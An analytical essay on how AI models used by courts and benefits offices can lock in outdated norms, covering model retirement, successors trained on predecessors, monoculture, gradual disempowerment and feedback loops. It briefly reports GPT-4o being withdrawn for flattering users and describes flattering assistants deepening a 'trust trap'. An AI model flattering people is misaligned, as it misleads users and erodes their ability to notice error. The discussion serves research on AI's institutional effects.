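These posts show why committed users objected, but not how many users agreed. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users could not choose the model, so that figure understates its popularity among those who could. Even so, a small group of users got one of the largest AI companies to delay retiring it.

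Attachment to a model can be a reason for concern as well as a reason to keep it. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence that the model had become too good at pleasing people. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. An institution could develop a similar preference without any emotional bond. Managers may like a model that approves the decisions they expect, and they are better placed than claimants to ask for it to stay in service longer.

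Customers of other companies have had less success keeping old models. In a Google forum thread, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, several people asked Google to keep that model because their teams depended on it. On 18 September 2026, Google announced that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available to existing users "until further notice". Google gave notice on 2 November, and from 1 December it sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model.

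### Government software that lasts for decades

Older government systems have had much longer lives. *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were about 8 to 51 years old. Seven of the ten agencies responsible had written modernisation plans, but only two of those plans included milestones, a description of the work and a decision on what to do with the old system.

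Money was part of the difficulty. A 2016 audit by the same office found that agencies had spent about three-quarters of their 2015 information technology money on operating and maintaining existing systems. This left little for replacements, and old systems become more expensive to maintain as fewer people understand them.

The agencies had their own copies of these systems, so no supplier could end them by switching off a server. People depended on the results every day, so it always seemed safer to keep a system running for another year. A rented language model, by contrast, disappears unless the supplier decides to keep offering it. A downloaded model would be much more like the old systems.

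The rest of an AI system can also outlast the model. The benefits office could use five language models in eight years while keeping the same forms, database and instructions, including the one that treats everyone at an address as a single household. In a harmless example from Pahlka, the US Postal Service has used machines to read addresses since the 1960s. It has replaced the machines but kept the decision to automate the job.

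### Fixed terms, funded updates and sunset clauses

Three proposals would require institutions to reconsider their models. The simplest is a fixed term. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh suggested replacing AI judges every three years. No model in the table was or will be available for that long, so the limit would rarely affect a court that rents its model. It would matter for a court that owns its model, since nobody else would retire it.

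Volokh's method of selecting AI judges might be more useful than the time limit. A panel of experts would compare a program's opinions with those of about ten human judges without knowing who wrote which. The program would qualify if its opinions were at least as persuasive as the average human judge's. If every successor had to pass this test, the panel could reject one that applied a standard of reasonable notice to a tenant that was ten years out of date. This safeguard would weaken if the experts had learned the law mainly from the previous program's opinions.

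Crootof favours mandatory updates with dedicated funding, which would address the backlog that the American auditors found. The funding is probably more important than the mandate. Pahlka argues that agencies already have an unlimited number of mandates, and that telling them to do something doesn't help them do it. A court that was required to update but had no money for it might install the latest version without testing it, whereas a court with funding could at least act when somebody noticed a problem, even if no rule required it to. A funded update could still leave the model's knowledge of the law unchanged, because a newer version can have the same training cutoff as an older one, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

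A sunset clause ends an authorisation on a set date unless somebody renews it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott, in the August 2026 paper for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, proposes such clauses for public-sector systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Parliament and regulators could require re-approval after a specified period, taking into account changes in law, technology and public expectations. An agency that does nothing normally keeps its system, but under a sunset clause it would lose its authorisation to use it.

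The effect of a renewal requirement depends heavily on who makes the decision. If Robodebt had needed re-approval after three years, it would have come up for review in July 2018, about sixteen months before the government abandoned the method. The department would probably have approved its own scheme, since it had already disregarded legal advice and tribunal rulings. An outside body with access to that advice might have stopped it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes an independent authority, accountable to Parliament, that could prevent a system's use.

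Renewal could also become a formality if the agency has no other way to do the work. A regulator is unlikely to shut down a system that a million people rely on to pay their rent. The same paper recommends contracts that let an agency replace individual parts and that leave the data, logs and model files with the state. These terms would make a refusal to renew more credible, and an agency can get them most easily before it signs. The paper also recommends that the public sector develop open-source alternatives. These would reduce its dependence on suppliers, but they would need a sunset clause most of all, because no supplier would set a date for retiring them.

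### When a new model learns from the old one

Replacing a model may change little if the successor learned from its predecessor's decisions. Suppose parliament has changed the definition of a household, but the old model still applies the earlier one in every relevant case. The office trains the new model on a mixture of past decisions and correct examples. Let q be the share of cases in which a model applies the old definition, and w the share of the successor's training examples that come from the previous model. If the successor reproduces its training mixture exactly, then

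q_new = w × q_old

When half the examples come from the predecessor, the old definition's share halves with every replacement. When 90% do, the share takes nearly seven replacements to halve, which is almost nine years if each model serves for sixteen months.

The result would be worse if the successor applied whichever definition was more common in its examples. The old definition would then survive every replacement as long as the previous model supplied more than half of the examples. These cases are invented. A developer could avoid the problem by removing the outdated decisions or giving the new definition more weight.

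General-purpose models from large developers probably inherit less, since they are trained on many sources. The switch from Prisma to Drizzle between two Claude models shows that a new version can reverse an earlier preference even with the same training cutoff. But developers also adjust new models to please users of the old ones. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o helped shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. An office can also pass on old habits by giving the new model its predecessor's notes on earlier cases.

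Testing, like training, can carry an old model's errors into its replacement. An office without an independent record of correct decisions may test a new model by checking how often it agrees with the old one. If the office requires 95% agreement on claims that depend on the definition of a household, each new version can correct at most 5% of those claims. Correcting half of them would take at least ten replacements, or about thirteen years. Fibresolve's manufacturer could measure its new version's accuracy against patients' diagnoses, but benefit claims have no equivalent of a diagnosis to test against.

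The office could create its own standard by having experienced assessors decide a random sample of claims each year without seeing the model's answers. It could then train and test each new model on those decisions. A few hundred claims would quickly show if the model was using the wrong definition of a household, but would be too few to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 6%.

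## Human officials compared with fixed models

Human officials also apply old rules for decades, so the fair comparison for a fixed model is with them, not with an ideal official who adapts at once. An office that tests its models against experienced assessors assumes that the assessors' own standards are up to date, which they may not be. But an institution staffed by people can change without an outside order if its members change their minds or newcomers who think differently replace them.

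### Rules that become ends in themselves

In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (reproduced in *Sociological Theory*), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why officials cling to rules. He started from Max Weber's description of bureaucracy. General rules spare superiors from issuing instructions for every case, but officials then have to sort each case into a category. This works only if they apply the rules reliably, so organisations train and reward them for strict compliance. In time, Merton argued, officials come to value compliance for its own sake and forget what a rule was for. They then can't adapt to cases that the rule's writers did not foresee.

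Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Applicants for American citizenship needed five years of continuous residence, and the naturalization bureau held that Balchen had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica with an American expedition.

Merton attributed some of this rigidity to careers. Officials who expect promotion by seniority and a pension have much to lose by bending a rule. A model has no career to protect, and an operator can tell it in one line to consider the purpose of a residence requirement. But if the agency trained the model on decisions like Balchen's, the model would probably reproduce them. Merton illustrated his theory with examples but took no measurements, so his essay can't show how common such rigidity is.

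### Whether adults change their minds

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Either many people had changed their minds, or people who held the old opinion had died and younger people had replaced them.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared these explanations across 183 survey items on opinions and habits. They used data from 2006 to 2014, when the survey interviewed the same people three times over four years. If people update their opinions, each answer starts from the previous one:

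yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

where vₜ stands for new influences, which carry over into later answers. If opinions are settled, each answer starts from a permanent personal tendency U, and new influences wear off:

yₜ = U + vₜ

With updating, the answer from the second interview is the best guide to the third, and the answer from the first adds nothing. With settled opinions, both earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

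E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one, and φ is the second interview's share of that prediction. A φ of 0.5 means settled opinions, and values closer to 1 mean more updating.

There was no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 items, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people asked, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If every change had been a mistake or a passing mood, about 129 of them would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That figure is probably too low, because some people who changed their minds for good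 are among the 129. If lasting changers always repeat the new answer and the others do so half the time, there were about 37 lasting changers, still only 1.6% of the sample.

Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, while leading politicians were also changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana also grew, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones. Age mattered for some items, such as general political views, where evidence of updating disappeared after age 30.

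Changes in public behaviour, such as joining a party or going to church, lasted better than changes in private opinion, probably because other people help to sustain them. This is encouraging for institutions, because a new rule that comes with training, supervision and colleagues who follow it may change officials' behaviour long before it changes their opinions.

The method can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it. Four years is also a short period. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running surveys. It points to growing evidence that people change after major life events, and proposes a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. None of this research is about judges or officials in particular.

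### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this idea in biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used software that groups articles by subject to define 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent papers, and compared these subfields with 31,142 others around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

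After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and after five years their extra papers fully made up for the decline. Those papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They addressed the subfield's usual topics but drew on newer work from outside it, and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's papers. Most of the growth came from people who had been working in other fields rather than from the scientist's old rivals.

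The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels, and only three edited journals. The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure.

Planck claimed more than these results show. The newcomers rarely overturned what the subfield already believed, and earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept major new theories more slowly than beginners do. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to other sciences, and courts and benefits offices are even less like the field they studied.

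Where new officials come from may matter more for institutions than the deaths of their predecessors. A retiring judge's replacement has lived a different life and often had a different career, whereas a new model may have learned from largely the same text as the old one. If every court consulted the same model, lawyers might also stop making arguments they expected it to reject, but nobody appears to have tested this.

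### A bench and a model compared

The example below compares a group of judges with a fixed model by the age of the norms they apply, meaning the number of years since the judge or model learned each norm from society. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to show what the result depends on.

- A court has 25 judges. Each year one joins at 50 and one retires at 75, so their ages are spread evenly between the two.
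- Judges form their view of what is normal by the age of 25. After that, they bring a share k of their views up to date each year.
- The model's training text reflects norms that were on average five years old at the training cutoff. The court starts using the model a year after the cutoff and replaces it after two years.

The model's norms are then six years old when it enters service and eight when it leaves, an average of seven. For a judge who turned 25 t years ago, the average age of the norms is

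A(t) = (1 − e^(−kt)) / k

or simply t if the judge never updates. Averaging over the whole bench gives these results:

| Share of views a judge updates each year | Average age of the bench's norms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5 years |
| 0.5% | 34.1 years |
| 5% | 16.7 years |
| 10% | 9.7 years |
| 15% | 6.6 years |

On most questions in the survey, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in their views over two years. If judges updated their views at a similar rate, about half a percent a year, the model's norms would be 27 years newer than theirs. Judges would have to update about 14% of their views every year for their norms to be as recent as the model's.

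The survey rate is probably too low for judges. On many questions society's views barely changed, so there was nothing to update. Judges also hear arguments from both sides and are subject to the "natural updating" that Re and Solow-Niederman described. Most importantly, a judge who follows a higher court's new ruling applies the new norm regardless of private opinion. The true rate for judges is unknown, and it affects the comparison more than any other assumption.

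The model's advantage also depends on how the court uses it:

| Model | Average age of its norms |
|---|---|
| Replaced every two years | 7 years |
| Kept for 20 years | 16 years |
| Replaced every two years, but training text lags by 15 years | 17 years |
| Replaced every two years, but each version takes 90% of its norms from the last | 25 years, after many replacements |
| Kept for 50 years | 31 years |

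In every row, the model has newer norms than judges who never update. A model kept for 20 years is about level with judges who update 5% of their views a year, and the models in the last two rows are clearly worse. Rented models are rarely available for more than two and a half years, so a model would reach the longest service lives only if a court ran its own copy. Any court that trained new models on old decisions could carry norms over from one version to the next.

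### What the average hides

Suppose, as in the earlier court example, that this year people come to expect two days' notice from a landlord instead of a few hours. If judges never change their views, the first judge who grew up with the new expectation joins the bench in 25 years. Five of the 25 judges hold it after 30 years, half after about 38, and all of them after 50.

The model applies the old standard to every tenant until a version trained on newer text replaces it, perhaps in six to eight years, and the standard then changes for all tenants at once.

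Most tenants would prefer the model's timetable. The model also treats tenants equally, whereas in year 30 a tenant before the human bench has a one-in-five chance of drawing a judge with the newer view. But disagreement among judges leads to the appeals through which higher courts change a rule. A single model produces no conflicting decisions to alert anyone that the standard is in doubt. A mistake in the new version also affects every case from its first day, while a mistaken new judge affects one case in 25.

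Judges and models also differ in who controls when they are replaced. Where retirement is compulsory, no official can delay the turnover of judges for long, but a model is replaced only when somebody chooses a new version. A developer may choose one for commercial reasons, and a ministry that runs its own model could keep a version because it likes the results, or return to an earlier one.

### Why a shared model can make everyone worse off

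Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. The usual worry about monoculture is a shared failure, as when one disease destroys a whole crop.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

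In a small invented example of the effect, three applicants are worth 12, 3 and 0 to a firm. A firm's own ranking is right 50% of the time and the algorithm's is right 60% of the time. Otherwise, each ranking is random. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 6.56 | 6.33 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.05 | 6.50 |

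Each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 6.50 each, less than the 6.56 they had before. If one firm alone went back to its own ranking, its result would fall to 6.33. When the firms judge separately, the later one often finds the best applicant if the earlier one overlooks her. With a shared list, the later firm just takes the next name.

According to the theorem, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them jointly worse off. The result requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the applicant ranked first on either list must still be better on average than the one ranked second. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

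The loss in the example is only about 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm is right 65% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

A shared model can harm individual applicants far more than its average error rate suggests. If five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her in about one case in 3,000. If they all use the same model, all five will reject her in one case in five. A benefits claimant faces the same problem when an appeal goes to a second copy of the model that refused the claim.

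Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs.

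Arguments may also converge. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, cites a comparison of essays by people and by models. Models from different companies repeatedly used the same small set of arguments, which the researchers called "argument collapse". The column also cites a series of studies in which essays by people collectively had two to eight times as much creative content as those by GPT-4.

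Canadian judges may not delegate decisions to AI, but some use it to summarise facts or law, and parts of these summaries can end up in judgments. The column raises the concern that this would narrow the common law, which grows because judges reason in different ways. It describes some uniformity in judgments as good but argues that judges should choose it. But essays are only indirect evidence about courts. A reader of the column suggested a better test, tracking whether judgments cite a shrinking set of authorities and grow more alike in wording than before judges had AI.

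Models don't always agree. In the experiment on breaking contracts, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice. An institution that uses models from several suppliers would therefore get varied answers to some questions and similar answers to others, and it would have to run tests to tell which.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Unlike an automated institution, a human one also depends on the people who work in it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people at all.

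Economies have needed workers, states have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and cultures have needed people to create and pass on ideas. A government that needs people has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. People also have influence beyond voting and buying because they can strike, resign or refuse an order. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more roles, institutions lose those reasons and people lose that influence, even if no AI system seeks power. Loss of influence in one area can also spread to others, for example if companies that no longer employ many people use their wealth to shape the law.

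Needing people gives an institution a reason to listen to them, but that reason may not be strong enough. The Colorado caseworkers who entered fictitious data to get around their program's errors had influence because the program still needed them. If software had done their work too, more claimants might have received what the faulty rules prescribed. But Robodebt continued for years despite warnings from the department's own lawyers.

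A fixed model that can assess claims is enough to make the assessors unnecessary, even if it doesn't learn while in use. But the argument does require AI to stay competitive, and a single model frozen for decades probably wouldn't, because its mistakes would accumulate until the office needed people again. Replacing the fixed model with a new one every year or two avoids this problem.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will keep changing in directions that people no longer control, which is a different danger from rules that never change. A benefits office can face both. Its rules may stay the same because nobody inside has a reason to question them, or change because a supplier finds another version cheaper. In both cases, claimants have lost a way to influence the result.

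Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), give the most detailed reply. Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, its income goes by default to the owners of capital, and governments can tax it. Politicians and company heads would also have AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. So if AI reliably does what its operators intend, Davidson expects a few people to become extremely powerful, and thinks it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be an improvement, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

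This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it only weakly answers the concern about institutions, because a claimant who can't get an unjust rule changed is no better off because a minister still could. Concentrated power would make lock-in easier, because fewer people would have to agree to keep a rule.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better information and better AI than we have now. But by then, gradual automation may have removed the experienced staff and independent appeals that an agency would need in order to respond.

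In a follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers often accept the economic part of the argument but avoid its implications for the state and culture. Davidson discusses the economy, the state and culture. Still, the suggestion that governments could tax AI's income works only if the state wants to share the proceeds, and whether it would is part of the dispute.

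Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. Expectations can also change the outcome. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expect AI to take away their influence may organise against it long before it could. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries rather than the steady decline others foresee.

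The campaign to keep GPT-4o is a small-scale example of users forcing a large company to change its plans. But paying customers could cancel their subscriptions, much as striking workers can withhold their labour. Kulveit and colleagues predict that resistance will weaken as institutions come to need people less, so its success today is limited evidence that it will work in later decades. People who receive benefits already have little to withhold from the office that pays them. They rely mainly on votes, courts, the press and officials willing to take their side.

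## Systems that keep learning compared with fixed models

An adaptive system, which keeps learning from its own use, can drop an old rule without anyone deciding to remove it. This may not prevent lock-in, because some of its data come from people it has already influenced and cases it has already decided. That is the worry about the "self-learning" Dutch risk model. Such a system can relearn its own earlier outputs from its users and become more confident in them each time.

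### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues model this worry mathematically. Suppose 100 people and an AI adviser are estimating the same quantity, such as the share of benefit claims that contain errors. Everyone keeps making observations, each with some random error. The adviser collects people's estimates and combines them into its own. People then combine the adviser's answer with their own observations as though the two were independent. Because the adviser's answer already includes what they told it, they count their own evidence twice. The adviser learns these overconfident estimates in the next round and passes them on again.

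Let N be the number of participants including the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each trip from the people to the adviser and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

g = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if g is at most 1. If g is greater than 1, the chance of that is zero. In their numerical runs with g at 1.1, the group became certain of a wrong number every time.

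With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.2, g is 2. If people make one new observation per round trip, the first round's observations end up with half the total weight, the second round's with a quarter, and the third round's with an eighth. Later evidence hardly counts, however much of it arrives, so the random errors of the first few rounds never average out. If g is 0.5, old evidence never counts more than about twice, and new observations eventually correct the early errors.

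A group of 100 people crosses the threshold when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Having millions of users doesn't make lock-in certain, though. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. If the adviser averaged its users' evidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and g would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the adviser more than themselves.

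A model that has stopped learning from its users has λ₁ = 0, so g is also 0. In this theory, a fixed model can mislead people for a while, but their own observations eventually outweigh its influence. A series of fixed models can still create a feedback loop if developers train each one on text that people wrote with help from the previous one. Each cycle then takes a whole model generation.

The theory also applies only to questions with a true answer that people can observe. Benefit claims have a true error rate, but there is no true answer to what counts as a reasonable excuse for a late form. On questions like that, a loop could reduce the variety of opinions, but nobody could show that the result was false.

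### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's opinion ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four subjects. In the run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9.

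A hundred copies of one small model are a poor stand-in for a hundred people, because they share the same habits of agreeing and exaggerating. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the subject, and in the formal model such evidence is what rescues the group when g is low. Measuring how much the authority's learning contributed would require comparing these runs with runs in which the authority never updated its view.

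The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through one website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts branching into more specific ones. They measured diversity by how much of the tree lies between two concepts picked at random. A score of 0 means the concepts are identical, and 1 means they are unrelated. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

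Over the whole period, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On three dates, the website switched to a newer version of a model, and each time the trend in diversity bent downwards. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

A change in the trend of users' messages right after a switch to a new model version doesn't show that the model's learning from users caused the change. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and if it wrote better code or refused more political role-play, people would start typing different things the same day. A feedback loop also takes time, because people have to absorb the new model's views and a later model has to learn those views back from them. A change right after a switch can show at most the first of these steps. The messages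 also only record what people asked about, and someone can ask about fewer moral topics without changing their beliefs.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the main result suggests. For the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo version, diversity clearly fell on the main measure but not on several others, and one moved in the opposite direction. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

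Habit could explain part of any narrowing. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), another analysis of chat logs, found that people settle into two to four ways of phrasing their requests after a few sessions, even as they keep requesting more kinds of things. These habits show that users' writing can narrow without any learning by the model, but they form gradually, so they don't easily explain a change in trend on a particular date.

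As the co-writing experiments showed, a model doesn't need to learn to change its users. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models adapted to the person's history or survey answers and others did not. Several of the changes over the week came mainly from repeated exposure, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. An AI company could properly test the feedback loop between a model and its users by randomly assigning one group a model that keeps learning from that group and another group a frozen copy. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials along these lines.

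### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can also learn from outcomes it helped to bring about, even if nobody changes an opinion. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest. The higher payments make these borrowers more likely to default, which seems to confirm the prediction. If θₜ stands for the model in use in round t, D(θₜ) for the data that its use produces, and ℓ for the size of an error, retraining chooses

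θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with cases Z drawn from D(θₜ)

So each new model is the best one for the world that the previous model created.

In an example with invented figures, 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points of actual risk because it leads to higher interest. Two banks start with wrong predictions, one too high and the other too low.

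| | Cautious bank: predicted | Cautious bank: actual | Trusting bank: predicted | Trusting bank: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 14% | 0% | 6% |
| After one retraining | 14% | 11.6% | 6% | 8.4% |
| After two | 11.6% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| After many | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In general, if s is the risk that doesn't depend on the model and b is the strength of the model's influence, then

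fₜ₊₁ = s + b × fₜ

and the prediction f settles at s/(1 − b) as long as b lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a broader version. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to a change in the model, relative to how sharply the error measure penalises a wrong choice. If b were 1.2, the cautious bank's prediction would rise from 20% to 30% and then 42%, until it expected nearly everyone to default.

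Learning does better than a fixed model in this example. A bank that never retrained would go on predicting 20% while 14% defaulted. Retraining removes the original prejudice completely and so reduces defaults. But the bank's own interest charges cause four percentage points of the final 10% default rate, and further retraining can't reveal this because the prediction now matches the data. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable" and show that a stable model does not always have the smallest error once its own influence is counted.

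*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a model's influence can be calculated from two rounds of retraining, so the bank could still work it out. Here the prediction moved from 20% to 14% and then to 11.6%, so the model's influence is b = (11.6 − 14)/(14 − 20) = 0.4, and the underlying risk is 14 − 0.4 × 20 = 6%. The calculation fails if something else, such as a recession, changed the default rate between rounds.

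Retraining can settle on different predictions for two groups with the same underlying risk. If high interest hurts poorer borrowers more, so that b is 0.7 for them, their predicted risk settles at 20%, twice the figure for everyone else. Every later check would confirm that they default twice as often. Hardt's proofs also assume that every kind of case stays in the data. If the cautious bank refused anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it would never lend to this group, so it would never see the group's true default rate or correct its first mistake.

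Repeatedly retraining a model doesn't always lead to stable predictions. In a case adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank offers help to any group that it expects to default, and the help always works. The group then repays, the retrained model predicts no defaults, the bank withdraws the help, and everyone in the group defaults. The predictions alternate forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously updating systems reaches stability, however the model affects the data. In the bank's case, the stable result must be a mixture of the two predictions, since neither is stable alone. For institutions, stability has a drawback as well as a benefit, because it also hides the bank's own contribution to the defaults.

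How fast the original model's influence fades depends heavily on whether old training data is kept. Hardt considers language models trained partly on fresh text and partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each training set is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the original model's influence halves in about seven rounds, as in the example of the old household definition. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds to it each round, with the same fresh share and a first dataset as large as one round's additions, halving takes about 1,500 rounds. An agency that never removes old decisions from its training data could therefore update its system every month and barely change it.

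### Following a norm that has changed

The case for learning is strongest when society has moved on and the model hasn't. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Changing circumstances reward different values over time, and people gradually adjust to them. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it at a rate λ. It also pulls the user towards that picture with strength α, because people pick up values from an assistant they rely on. If circumstances change steadily and people adjust to them at a rate w, users lag behind by

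(1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps

In the paper's default settings, w is 0.05 and α and λ are both 0.1. People without an assistant lag 20 steps behind their circumstances, and people with one lag 40 steps behind. If the assistant learned ten times more slowly, its users would lag by 220 steps. If it were frozen, they would move at only a third of the speed of their circumstances, so the lag would keep growing forever.

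Sudden changes gave a similar result. After a large shock, a population with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while one with strongly influential assistants stayed out of date for the rest of the run. Its simulated users still used their assistants heavily, because they judged an assistant by whether it agreed with them, and both were out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". An assistant that flatters its users makes the trap harder to escape, since they can't tell that its picture of them is out of date.

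The model's assumptions favour this conclusion. In the model, circumstances always indicate which values are right, and the assistant can only pull people towards their own past. Any assistant therefore slows its users' adaptation to change, and the best one has no influence at all. An assistant that told people about changes they hadn't noticed would help them adapt faster, but the model omits this possibility.

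*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares fixed models with models that keep learning. In its theory, each writer has a preferred style and moves part of the way towards an AI model's style. The model can stay fixed, be retrained on everybody's writing, or adapt to each writer separately.

In an invented example, half of all writers would use "they" for an unknown doctor 90% of the time without a model, and the other half would do so 10% of the time. Each writer moves halfway towards their model's usage. The fixed model predates this use of "they" and never produces it. Each personalised model learns half from its own user and half from all writers.

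| Model | Early adopters | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Fixed | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Shared, retrained on everyone | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Personalised | 77% | 23% | 50% |

The fixed model halves the use of the new form, while the retrained model keeps average use at the level the writers would have chosen on their own. Both models reduce the difference between the two groups from 80 points to 40. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that the reduction is the same for both models whenever everyone conforms to the same degree. In their simulations where some people conformed more than others, the retrained model led to less variety than the fixed one.

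This seems to contradict *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where learning leads the whole group astray. The results differ because Thejaswi and colleagues assume that writers have their own preferences, which never fade, whereas in the theory of Qiu and colleagues the feedback loop can grow strong enough to outweigh people's own evidence. A learning system is therefore much safer among adults who formed their habits before using it than among people who learned to write, or to assess claims, with its help.

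### Whose feedback the system follows

What an adaptive system learns depends on who supplies its data, and the people harmed by a rule rarely supply it. Suppose parliament has changed the definition of a household, and the benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people under the old one. Ten of them appeal and win. If the system learns from final decisions, it receives 90 refusals and 10 awards for the same kind of claim, so it will predict that refusal is usually right. A fixed model would have made the same 100 mistakes, but with the adaptive system the office also has new data that appear to support them. If the system learned only from the appeals, it would receive ten awards and correct itself.

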